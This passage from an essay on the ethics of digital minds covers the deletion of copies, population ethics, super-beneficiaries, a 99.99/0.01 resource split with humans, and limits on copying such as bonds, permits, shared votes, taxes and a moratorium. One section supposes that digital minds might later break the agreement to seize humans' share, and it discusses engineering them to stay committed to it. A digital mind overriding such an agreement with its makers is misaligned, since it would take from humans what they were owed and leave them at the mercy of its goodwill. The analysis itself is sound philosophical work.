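They give several reasons why short lives might be bad. Dying young could be a great loss for a mind that might have lived much longer, and very unfair if others lived long lives. Either would give these minds a strong claim to resources that could extend their lives. Death might also be bad in itself, apart from the future it takes away. If so, shorter lives would mean more of this harm per year of life.

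Hanson expects uploads to see it differently. In the blog post *Ems Like Alters*, he predicts that employers will make millions of copies of a trained upload and evict them when their training becomes obsolete. He argues that people's attitudes adapt to economic conditions, and writes that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well". He compares the copies to the alternate personalities of someone with multiple personalities, and says that clinicians try to get rid of these with little public objection. Even if Hanson is right about how people would come to feel, the copies might still lose something.

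Hanson compares losing a copy to forgetting a drunken party. This fits the tax advisers fairly well, since each deleted copy loses an hour of memories and an almost identical adviser carries on. But someone who forgets a party is still the person who went to it, whereas the surviving adviser spent that hour with a different client. A copy facing deletion would find the comparison reassuring only if it cared about the survivor much as it cared about its own future.

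The comparison gets weaker as the copies grow apart. A copy that has spent ten years learning a new trade and raising a virtual family has far more to lose than one that has spent an hour on a tax return. The comparison hardly applies when a company replaces every copy of an old mind with a different, newer one, because nobody is left who remembers the old mind's life.

Owners could back up each mind before stopping it. At Moravec's upper estimate of 10^15 bits per brain, saving all 999 advisers separately would take about 125 petabytes. Saving only what each had learned during the hour would probably take much less storage. Whether being backed up was better for the advisers than deletion would depend on whether anyone ever ran them again.

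A limit on how many minds could run at once would not prevent rapid turnover and might even encourage it, because a company at the limit would have to stop an old mind before starting a new one.

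## Is a larger digital population better or worse?

People who agree on how to count digital minds could still disagree about whether having more of them would be good. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers developed its main theories with human births in mind, but the theories apply to any minds that matter morally.

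Three imaginary populations show how the theories differ. A small, happy population has 10^10 digital minds, a little more than the number of humans alive today, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. A huge, drab population has 10^15 minds, each with a welfare of 1. A huge, happy population also has 10^15 minds, each with a welfare of 100. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the mind living it, so a life at 1 is barely worth living. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but the theories' rankings of the three populations depend only on the rough pattern of the numbers.

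### What the main theories imply

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it puts the huge, happy population first and the huge, drab one second. On the average view, only welfare per mind matters, so the two happy populations rank equally and the drab one ranks far below them.

Other theories modify one of these. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes variable value theories, on which an extra life adds less value when many others exist. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed level from each life's welfare before adding up the results, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level.

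| Theory | Small and happy | Huge and drab | Huge and happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10^12 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Average | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Variable value | 5 × 10^11 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Critical level of 10 | 9 × 10^11 | −9 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^16 |

The variable value row shows average welfare multiplied by N/(1 + N/10^10), where N is the number of minds. Units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

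The huge, happy population ranks first or ties for first in every row, but the theories disagree about how to rank the other two. With a critical level of 10, the drab population is much worse than no minds, even though each of its members has a life worth living. At 0.9, it scores about a hundred times as high as the small, happy population.

The average and critical-level views also have the unpleasant implication that adding miserable minds can be better than adding minds with positive welfare. Suppose the small, happy population already exists, and someone must add either 10^15 minds at welfare 1 or 10^10 minds at −50. The first option would cut the average from 100 to about 1, while the second would cut it only to 25, so adding the miserable minds is better on the average view. A critical level of 10 gives the same result. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves shows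 that the variable value theory in the table implies it too.

On the average view, the value of adding a digital population also depends on how many other lives there are and how well they go, including the lives of animals. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough other lives exist whatever we do, many theories of this kind come to agree with theories that add up a value for each life. Suppose there are 10^20 other lives, perhaps mostly animals, with an average welfare of 0.5. Adding the huge, drab population would then raise the average about 500 times as much as adding the small, happy one. If the other lives had an average welfare of 2, adding the drab population would lower the average.

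#### Making people happy or making happy people

Person-affecting views instead reflect the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, quoted by Greaves, that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". If the 10^10 happy minds already exist, adding more minds with welfare of 100 is neither better nor worse, provided the existing minds are unaffected. Moving to the huge, drab population would be worse, because each existing mind would lose 99 units of welfare.

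The slogan is hard to turn into a theory. If adding a mind at welfare 1 and adding the same mind at welfare 100 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be exactly as good as each other, but the second is plainly better. Some philosophers reply that outcomes with different people can't be compared. Greaves objects that a future of bliss is obviously better than a future of torment, even if different people live in each.

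Another version minimises harm, defined as the gap between a person's welfare and the best welfare they could have had. This version would often forbid creating digital minds with good lives, because software settings are easy to change and an engineer could nearly always have made a given mind somewhat happier. For example, if an engineer could give a mind a welfare of either 50 or 100, creating it at 50 would harm it by 50, so creating nobody would be better.

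Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones, a view called the procreative asymmetry. Suppose a software fault leaves one in every million members of the huge, happy population with a welfare of −100. That makes a billion minds miserable but lowers total welfare by only two parts in a million. On the simplest form of the asymmetry, only the billion bad lives count, so it would be better to create no one.

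Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), writing as utilitarians in *Population Ethics*, find this verdict perverse. Their example is a world of excellent lives in which a few people have a terrible disease. They accept that someone could hold a weaker asymmetry, on which good lives count for something but bad lives count for more. Under either version, there is a strong reason to find faults in a digital mind before making a quadrillion copies of it.

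### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, the huge, drab population is a thousand times better than the small, happy one, and a drab population needs only more than 10^12 members to be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 1984 wording, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

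Rejecting the total view does not avoid the problem, because Parfit reached the same conclusion without it, in small steps. His argument can start with ten billion minds at welfare 100. The first step adds ten billion more at 80, without affecting the others, which does not seem to make things worse. The second step moves all twenty billion to 91. This looks like an improvement, because the average rises from 90 to 91 and everyone is equal. There are now twice as many minds as at the start, but each has welfare of 91 instead of 100. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to an enormous population at welfare 1.

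Chappell and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the feeling that this is repugnant. People struggle to imagine how much a quadrillion small goods add up to. They may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. They may also imagine themselves in each population and choose the one they would rather join.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, tried to defend what he called lexical superiority, the idea that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh enough of a greater one. If friendship and great music are superior in this way to mild contentment, no number of mildly contented minds could make up for losing them. But quality can fall gradually, so the view implies that at some point a tiny drop in quality would be so bad that no increase in numbers could compensate for it.

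A critical range offers a compromise. Suppose the critical level could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 10, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. The huge, happy population is then better than the small, happy one. The drab population scores higher than the small, happy one at 0 but lower at 10, so it is neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids saying that the drab population is better, but it won't satisfy people who are sure it is worse.

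According to Greaves, several mathematical proofs show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that most people find compelling. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is one way to avoid the conflict in all of these proofs, which is one reason some philosophers accept it.

#### Why copying makes the choice practical

The Repugnant Conclusion has mostly been a test for ethical theories, because no government could arrange for a quadrillion human births. A digital society might actually face the choice between a few well-off minds and many poor ones, since someone who controlled a large amount of hardware could divide it either way. Competition for work might also push the population towards many poor minds without anyone choosing that outcome.

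The total view does not always favour the poorest population that hardware can support. Suppose minds share 1,000 units of computing equally. A mind with 1 unit can keep running but has zero welfare. With more, its welfare equals the square root of the extra units.

| Units per mind | Number of minds | Welfare per mind | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
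| 1.01 | 990 | 0.1 | 99 |

In this example, total welfare is highest when each mind gets twice what it needs to survive. If competition pushed shares down to 1.01 times what a mind needs, there would be nearly twice as many minds but a fifth of the total welfare. So even someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion could object to a population at subsistence.

### Good lives on a low income

All this assumes that minds with little money have bad lives. That is reasonable for humans, because warmth, food and medicine cost money. But a digital mind living at subsistence level does not get cold, catch diseases or grow old. Shulman and Bostrom add that virtual goods tend to be cheaper than the physical goods that meet the same needs for humans.

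A pleasant virtual room needs no more computing than an unpleasant one with the same amount of detail. Moravec estimated that a very detailed body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much memory as the mind itself, so a rich simulated world might need a lot of resources. But a mind with only enough resources for a plain room could still be comfortable and free of pain.

If changing mood also takes few resources, the huge, happy population might need about the same resources as the huge, drab one. That would make the Repugnant Conclusion much less of a practical worry, because someone who wanted a very large population would no longer have to accept drab lives. The four theories in the table all rank a large, happy population at least as high as a small, happy one.

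Leisure time would still be expensive, because running a mind for an hour on a virtual beach takes as much computing as running it for an hour of paid work. A mind that earned only enough to run while working could not afford the beach, even if simulating the beach itself took very little computing, unless the break made it more productive. Most of its happiness would have to come during work.

### What competition might remove

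Whether digital minds would enjoy their work depends partly on which minds employers copied. *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's considerations from *Superintelligence*. Employers might favour minds that liked working, and digital minds would be free of some present sources of unhappiness, such as injury. But it is unclear whether happiness makes people work harder. Firms may copy anxious accountants rather than cheerful ones if the anxious ones make fewer mistakes.

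Even if constant bliss took no extra computing, it could also make a mind less productive, because a mind that felt wonderful whatever it did might have little reason to finish its work. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it for ever. Competition would therefore tend to tie pleasure to useful work, and might keep some pain if it helped prevent errors.

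Bostrom considered a bleaker possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that competition could eliminate much of what people value. Activities such as play, art and conversation for its own sake take time and may not help anyone earn a living, so uploads that gave them up could outcompete those that didn't. Bostrom also feared that uploads might replace parts of their minds with more efficient specialised programs, until the resulting systems did excellent work but were no longer conscious.

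If consciousness disappeared, a population of 10^15 could have no welfare. On the total view, it would then be worse than ten billion happy minds, or even one. But competition would remove consciousness only if unconscious minds could do the same work with fewer resources. It would leave consciousness in place if consciousness is part of how a capable mind works, or comes automatically with the right kind of computation, but nobody knows whether either is true.

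These fears also assume that no authority can stop the competition. *Ems Evolve* (2017) argues that evolution among uploads is a concern only if power is so dispersed that a central government's ability to strongly enforce rules is doubtful. Because people disagree about what matters, the paper uses X to stand for what might be lost, such as consciousness or fun. Some people expect uploading itself to destroy X, while others think X would survive uploading but that later changes would remove it.

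Competition is unlikely to remove things that need no extra resources and do not affect work. A programmer could probably keep a virtual window with a view of the sea. Leisure, friendships and hobbies take up running time, so they are at much greater risk.

### Does choosing such a life make it good?

Hanson thinks that lives at subsistence can be well worth living, since uploads would probably stop agreeing to be copied if they weren't. Nearly all humans lived close to subsistence until a few centuries ago, so anyone who thinks such lives are worthless must think the same of most lives in human history.

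The historical comparison shows that poverty doesn't make a life worthless. It is weaker evidence that digital lives at subsistence would be good, because people living at subsistence in the past had festivals, children and idle winters, which competition among uploads might eliminate. But uploads might avoid some of what those people suffered, such as famine and toothache.

An upload's agreement to be copied is some evidence too, since it knows its own mind better than anyone else. But the original is agreeing on behalf of a copy that has to live with the result. The uploads that lenders favoured might also have unusually low standards or be too optimistic. If owners could copy minds without asking, there would be no agreement to count as evidence.

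Agreement is even weaker evidence if someone designed the mind to agree. Suppose a company builds a mind that wants only to process invoices and is grateful for every one. Its life is good if welfare consists of pleasure and the work really feels pleasant, and it might be excellent if welfare consists of getting what one wants, because the mind would have plenty of invoices to process.

Shulman and Bostrom describe preferences that would be even easier to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers consider preferences like these unreasonable and don't count satisfying them toward welfare. A common example is an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Many also hold that a good life needs things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whatever the person wants. On that view, the invoice processor could be completely satisfied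 and still have a poor life.

Hanson could reply that it is arrogant for comfortable people to tell a satisfied mind that its life is not worth living. That reply is fair when an upload has friends and interests and has thought about other ways to live, but less convincing when the company has removed the upload's ability to want anything else.

### Minds that gain more than humans do

In the example so far, the best digital lives have had the same welfare as good human ones. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. The idea builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything.

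Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways, and none of them depends on all the others.

Even if each digital mind had only an ordinary claim on resources, copying could produce so many minds that their combined claim would be enormous. Parfit thought it hard to imagine a single life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human lives, but it is easy to imagine a population millions of times as large.

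Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life. If energy were scarce, this would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds.

Running an existing digital mind faster can give it more life, which copying it does not, so even someone with a person-affecting view could count the speedup as an improvement.

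Designers of digital minds might create pleasures stronger than any human can feel, and they could give the minds easily satisfied preferences. They could also leave out boredom, hunger and jealousy, which evolved because they helped humans have children. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of reproducing, while no single meal offers a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures, and designers would not have to copy that imbalance. Designers could give minds deeper friendships or more patience with difficult projects.

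The size of a mind might matter as well. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the most efficient population would consist of vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

#### Where the argument is weak

Mathers, who wrote the critique as part of work for Arb Research, objects that the first route does not fit the definition of a super-beneficiary, which is a single being that uses resources more efficiently than any human. A thousand digital minds might have more total welfare than one human, but that doesn't show that any of them gets more welfare from a kilowatt-hour than a human does, or that digital minds are more efficient as a group. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have put the point about numbers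 in the wrong part of the paper.

The distinction affects what humans would owe. If one mind gains a million times as much from a resource as a human does, there is a strong case for giving it the resource even if no other digital mind exists. When the conflict comes instead from a million minds with ordinary claims, people could have avoided it by making fewer copies. But once those minds exist, each has a life to lose, and none of them is to blame for how many there are.

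Mathers also says that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to run. Humanity's total energy use averages about 2.5 kilowatts per person, so a human uses less power than a digital mind that draws 10 kilowatts on today's chips. On hardware as efficient as a brain, the digital mind would use less than a hundredth as much power as the human. The argument that digital minds will be cheap to run therefore depends on large improvements in efficiency that are physically possible but have not happened.

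Mathers suspects that the most intense pleasure possible may be the same for every conscious mind, because it is hard to say what would make one mind's best pleasure stronger than another's. A commenter objected that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, while for someone else the ratio might be 40. In that case, the two people could not have both equally intense best pleasures and equally intense worst pains. Mathers agreed that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea.

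The case that digital minds could have stronger preferences is also weak. In standard decision theory, multiplying the strength of all someone's preferences by a thousand changes none of their choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one mind wants something more than another does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this difficulty. The claims that digital minds could live cheaply and run fast are better supported because they rely on measurable facts about hardware, but how much welfare such minds would have still depends on whether they are conscious.

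### What super-beneficiaries could claim

A simple utilitarian would give all resources to whoever gained the most welfare from them. Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries existed and humans were no longer useful to them, this policy would mean letting humanity die out.

Most people are not simple utilitarians, and many moral theories let people keep what they own even when others would benefit more from it. But super-beneficiaries could have strong claims under rules that many people accept. For example, if a government paid out $100 trillion a year as an equal basic income, ten billion humans would get $10,000 each. If 10^15 digital minds were also entitled to it, everyone would get about 10 cents.

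Mathers replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Disabled people often receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair, so humans could receive more because they need more to survive. This answers the charge of discrimination, but the money would still be limited. If the same sum could keep either one human or a hundred digital minds alive, the digital minds could also claim it on the basis of need.

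The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that people have reason to oppose creating beings with such strong claims. A person-affecting view makes this easier to defend, since nobody who already exists would lose a happy life if these beings were never created. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of that view also implies there is no reason to protect future generations from climate change, a conclusion most people reject.

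Mathers thinks the reply is too quick. Someone can think both that creating happy people is neutral and that it matters how well future people's lives go. The dispute over climate change therefore doesn't show that anyone has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. But once they exist, their interests count even on a person-affecting view.

### Dividing resources 99.99 to 0.01

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and super-beneficiaries could both do well under a compromise. They compare giving everything to humans, or everything to super-beneficiaries, with a split that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent.

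On the total view, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think this split might also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as getting everything, because an economy with digital workers could be so much larger than today's. If the resources were the Sun's whole output, 0.01 percent shared among eight billion people would give each person almost 5 terawatts, about a quarter of all the energy humanity now uses.

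The compromise looks even better to people who don't know who will win a conflict. If a conflict were equally likely to give everything to humans or everything to super-beneficiaries, each side could expect only half of its best outcome. Humans who valued the compromise at 90 percent of their best outcome should prefer it unless they were more than 90 percent sure of winning. Someone with the total view should prefer it unless the super-beneficiaries had a more than 99.99 percent chance of winning. A person unsure which moral theory is right could also support the compromise, since it does well on several of them.

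The 90 percent figure is the weakest part of this argument. Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain how they reached it, and that Bostrom had earlier suggested humans might find expensive new ways to become much happier. If every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to human welfare, and wealth grows in proportion to energy, then 0.01 percent of the Sun's output would give humans about 70 percent of the welfare gain they could get from all of it. The full output would allow about 13 tenfold increases over today, and 0.01 percent would allow about 9. For the smaller share to provide 90 percent of the gain, the full output would have to increase wealth 10^40-fold, or later tenfold increases would have to add less welfare than earlier ones.

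Even at 70 percent, the split is a very good offer for people who would otherwise risk losing everything. Both sides also care that nobody creates minds with extremely bad lives, since a designer who could produce superhuman pleasure might be able to produce superhuman pain. Shulman and Bostrom would include preventing such lives in the bargain, even if that left humans somewhat worse off. Supporters of the procreative asymmetry would probably consider this the most important part.

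#### Why the split might not last

Those who agree to the split beforehand would mostly be humans, some of them speaking for minds that do not yet exist. Once those minds exist, they will not have promised anything, and they will not have to fear losing, which was one of the main reasons to compromise.

They might also have a moral argument for breaking the agreement. The humans' 0.01 percent of sunlight could run about 2 × 10^21 digital minds at 20 watts each, or roughly 240 billion for every human. To someone with the total view, leaving that share to humans could mean losing more good lives than there have ever been humans. That person might have supported the split when it prevented a conflict and oppose it afterwards, because each choice leads to more total welfare.

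As a practical measure, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making a large majority of digital minds happy and committed to the agreement, and having them pass this commitment on to the minds they design. It would have to survive many generations of copying. If minds that ignored the commitment could earn more by using the humans' share, they could grow faster than minds that kept to it. The commitment would last only if the majority could prevent that, so protecting humans would also depend on enforceable rules.

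Building minds to support a bargain that favours their makers also raises a moral question. People would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. Engineered obedience might also conflict with a child's deeper wishes, whereas designers might be able to build a digital mind without such a conflict.

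Designers have to give a digital mind some preferences, but not every choice is acceptable. They could give it a general respect for agreements and for vulnerable minorities, or they could make it unable to question the humans' share at all. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to the support societies give, at some expense, to elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Digital minds could accept that comparison for their own reasons only if their designers had left them able to reject it.

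## What limits on creating digital minds have been proposed, and would they work?

Many institutions work only because people multiply slowly. A government can promise every newborn a pension and every adult a vote because the population's size changes little from one year to the next. It could not safely assume this if the population included digital minds.

### Welfare funds and elections

The basic income of $10,000 a year from the last section would fail quickly if digital minds could claim it too. Suppose a million digital minds join the 10 billion humans sharing the $100 trillion fund, and the number of digital minds doubles every month.

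| Month | Digital claimants | Yearly payment to each claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $9,999 |
| 10 | 1 billion | $9,070 |
| 13 | 8 billion | $5,500 |
| 16 | 66 billion | $1,320 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | Just under $100 |

People would lose less than a tenth of their income in the first ten months and nearly all of the rest in the next ten. The fund would also help pay to run the copies that shrink everyone's share. Leaving aside the price of the machine, a copy that did no work and used $1,750 of electricity a year could cover that bill from its stipend until there were 57 billion claimants. If better hardware cut the bill to $1, the stipend would cover it until there were 100 trillion.

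Paying according to benefit instead of equally would not help humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a fund would spend its money on the minds that were cheapest to keep alive, giving a digital mind another year rather than a human another day. Their later *Propositions* concludes that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run.

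Elections would be even easier to break. If one party were about to win by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million, a rich supporter of the other could run 200,001 copies of a loyal upload on polling day and delete them that night. At the hardware prices in the wage example, a machine and its power cost about $8,000 a year, or $22 a day, so the copies would cost about $4.4 million. Requiring voters to live in the country for a year first would raise the cost to $1.6 billion, which a large company could still afford, and the cost would fall as hardware improved.

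The supporter would not need an upload to copy. Bostrom and Shulman write that once factories can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the making of such minds. Besides choosing who holds office, a digital majority could vote to change welfare payments and property law, so humans who planned to live on their shares would depend on its goodwill.

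### The garden-debris test

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging limits on digital minds by asking what people would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly. In their example, anyone can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 children a year. A few enthusiasts who couldn't afford to raise the children could bankrupt any welfare system, even if no one else used a reactor.

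Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans had reactors, societies would restrict how fast people could have children. If that would be acceptable for humans, they argue, similar restrictions may be acceptable for digital minds. They mention three possible rules: creators post a bond to support their offspring, governments issue a limited number of permits, or creators share their own votes with their copies.

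#### Bonds

A creator who posts a bond sets aside enough money to meet a mind's needs before making it. Human parents know roughly how long a child will depend on them, but a digital mind might need electricity for thousands of years. At 5 percent interest, $62,000 would pay $8,000 a year for ten years, and $160,000 would pay it indefinitely. If the law required the larger sum, creators would have to set aside $160 billion to double a population of a million minds.

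The required bond would shrink as hardware improved. For a mind that cost $1 a year to run, $20 would be enough, and someone with $20 trillion could endow a trillion minds. So a bond stops creators from leaving others to support their offspring, but it doesn't limit how many they create.

A bond that belonged to the copy would also let it keep running even if wages fell to nothing, because it would have an income from the start. In Hanson's scenario, a copy may instead start life owing money for its own hardware.

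#### Permits

A quota sets a ceiling, provided the law defines what counts as one mind and limits how fast it may run. Deciding who gets the permits is harder. If a mind can earn 50 a year and costs 1 to run, permission to create it is worth up to 49 a year. A company that bought the permit at auction would want to recover the price from the mind's wages. Similarly, when cities limited the number of taxis, much of the benefit went to licence owners rather than drivers. A quota would make the minds better off only if each of them owned its permit or had a legal right to keep most of what it earned.

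#### Shared votes

If the loyal upload had to split its one vote with its 200,001 copies, its party would gain nothing from the copying. The same method would protect the welfare fund. If each copy took half of its original's payment, the first million digital claimants and all their descendants would together never draw more than $10 billion a year. By month 20 each would get about one cent, while humans would still get nearly $10,000.

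Splitting votes would disadvantage copies that have grown apart from their originals. After thirty years of separate work and friendships, a copy may disagree with its original about everything, yet it would have only half a vote, or a quarter if it made a copy of itself. Hanson thought that large families of copies would find obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature, which would suit families whose members still thought alike.

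Sharing votes is also difficult with minds that a company builds from scratch, because the company has no vote to share. The law would have to give these minds a fraction of some employee's vote or none at all. Either way, millions of minds could be governed by people they had no real say in choosing.

### Preventing bad lives

A creator could obey all of these rules and still make ten minds and keep them miserable. Most parents love their children, which gives the children some protection, but Bostrom and Shulman observe that a firm or a state making minds for profit may have no such feelings. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of how they would be treated or how they were built.

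Bostrom and Shulman suggest designing digital minds and their surroundings so that the minds' experience is good for the overwhelming majority of their subjective time and never very bad. Because a designer can make a mind approve of its own existence, they would try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. They also worry that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agree to their treatment.

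Nobody knows how to measure a digital mind's welfare, so for now a regulator could check only indirect signs, such as whether a mind can refuse work or ask someone outside the company for help. Regulators could also require creators to test a design before copying it. If a new design has a one in ten chance of being miserable, the expected number of miserable lives is 0.1 when one mind is made and 100 million when a billion are released at once. The mind in the trial might still suffer, but the difference in scale is a good argument for a temporary limit on copies of any new mind.

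### Would property rights be enough?

One alternative is to have no population policy beyond ordinary property and contract law. Anyone may create a mind if they give it enough resources to live on, and nobody else has to support it. A family that divides its wealth among a million copies makes its own members poorer without taking anything from its neighbours. No official has to decide how many minds there should be. Creating minds to claim other people's money would also bring no profit, because the new minds would have no right to it.

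This would solve the problem of the welfare fund, and it requires much less of governments than a quota would. But newcomers who supported themselves could still raise the price of land and energy, which would hurt people who owned neither.

A property system also needs a way to decide who owns things at the start. Bostrom and Shulman note that nearly all the solar system's resources lie in outer space, where existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework. If asteroids belonged to whoever reached them first, the groups that multiplied fastest could claim most of them, leaving little for slower-growing groups. Bostrom and Shulman propose adding to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. Dividing the resources in advance would make it much safer to let property rights and contracts govern reproduction.

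### Tax copies or ban them?

In 1994, Hanson advised politicians under pressure to tax uploads and copies and compensate the people who would otherwise lose. The earlier wage example shows how this might work. In that example, 1,000 humans own all the capital, and copying continues until the wage falls from 100 to 1, the cost of keeping a copy running. If the government taxed each copy 1 and divided the money equally among the humans, copying would stop when the wage reached 2.

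| | No copying | Untaxed copying | Copying with a tax of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Wage | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Tax money for each human | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Income of a human with no capital | 100 | 1 | 2,502 |
| Income of a human with average capital | 200 | 10,001 | 7,502 |

In this example, every human, including those who own nothing, is better off with a tax on copying than with a ban. The figures depend on how quickly wages fall as workers are added and on everyone paying the tax.

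In a footnote, Hanson conceded that if copies are counted individually, the poor would be paying the relatively rich. Each copy in the table gives up half its wage to people with more than a thousand times its income. Abolishing the tax would not help the copies for long, because further copying would bring the wage back down to 1. In the long run, the tax leaves owners of capital with 5,000 each instead of 10,000 and prevents 7.5 million copies from being made. How bad it is that those copies are never made depends on whether life at subsistence is good and whether it matters if good lives never begin.

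A ban would also have to last, and Hanson expected that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would develop uploads anyway. By then computers would be cheaper, so copying would spread faster once it began. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job before equally able people could be scanned. He concluded that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal.

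A delay could still be useful if governments used it to prepare. A country that spent ten years giving its citizens shares in the companies that would profit from copying could be better prepared for a sudden change than it would have been for a slow one. Hanson's point applies more strongly to governments that would ban copying and then do nothing.

### Would limits damage digital cultures?

Hanson later gave a more unusual reason to let digital populations grow. His July 2024 blog post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that human cultures are changing quickly in ways that may make them worse at surviving. He thinks that in the past, a culture with harmful norms would often lose out to a neighbour with better ones. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, and rich societies rarely fail badly enough to be replaced. He sees low birth rates as one result, and expects a falling population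 to eventually halt innovation.

Digital minds could make up for the missing people, but Hanson thinks their cultures might drift too unless something, such as competition, weeded out bad norms. If regulation allowed the population to grow faster than the economy, wages would fall to subsistence, and digital societies could again succumb to poverty, disease and war. Societies whose norms helped them survive would replace the others. By this argument, a population limit that kept everyone comfortable would remove the pressure that keeps cultures healthy.

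Hanson also fears that humans will control digital minds so tightly that they are in effect slaves, with no chance to develop their own norms. He later published *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, dated 12 August 2024 in his list *My Culture Posts*. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes people will treat AIs as neither sacred nor satanic, because too much love might lead people to shield AIs from capitalism, and too much fear might lead them to tie AIs to human culture by law.

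Hanson calls his diagnosis plausible but not obvious. Even if he is right, selection favours norms that spread, and these need not make anyone's life go well. For example, a culture that persuaded its members to give up sleep, friends and retirement might spread very successfully. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduced best in the very short run.

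Correcting bad norms may also not require poverty. Digital communities could compete for members, with each mind free to leave a badly run community for a better one, while a limit on numbers kept all of them above subsistence. Hanson could reply that comfortable people tolerate bad norms for a long time, which is how he thinks the problem arose. But his complaint about slavery is about control over what digital minds value. A government could limit how many copies a mind makes each year and still leave it free to choose its religion, politics and friends.

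### Creating none for now

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone much further than a quota and called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The case for a moratorium is that if nobody can tell whether a program suffers, a company could create a miserable mind, mistake its distress for meaningless output and run a million copies before finding out. Waiting would do much less harm, at least if it is no loss when a happy life never begins, because a mind that nobody creates cannot suffer, feel deprived or need legal protections that governments have yet to write.

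People with the total view can reply that every year of delay also prevents good lives, if digital minds would mostly be happy. Delay would also harm some people alive now, such as a dying patient who hoped to continue as an upload. Bostrom and Shulman think superintelligent digital minds should eventually exist and thrive, so for them a moratorium could only be temporary. A few decades is short compared with a future that might last billions of years, so someone with the total view might gladly accept the delay if it made that future more likely to go well.

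The more practical difficulty is deciding what to forbid. Researchers trying to build a conscious machine would know that the moratorium applied to them. Most companies, however, are trying to build useful products and could say in good faith that they were not knowingly risking consciousness. A strict interpretation might stop a large part of AI research to prevent something that may be impossible, while a lenient one would miss a conscious mind made by accident. Forbidding the mass copying of any system that might plausibly be conscious would face the same uncertainty about which systems are conscious, but it would interrupt less research and prevent the largest mistakes.

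In the 2023 version of their paper, Bostrom and Shulman judged that too little was known yet to call for government regulation. They recommended smaller voluntary steps, such as having the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. They did not expect significant regulation unless AI advanced dramatically, almost to the point of human-like personal assistants. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so political demand for rules may come sooner than they expected, but it is not much easier to say which systems the rules should protect.

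### Which problems need a cap on numbers?

Most of the problems that seem to call for a population limit have a more direct remedy.

| Problem | A rule that addresses it | Is a cap on numbers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drained welfare funds | Bonds, or payments split between original and copy | No |
| Bought elections | Votes split between creator and copies | No |
| Falling wages | A tax on copies, or shares in capital for everyone | Only to keep wages themselves high |
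| Miserable lives | Minimum standards, inspection and trials before copying | Only while a design is new |
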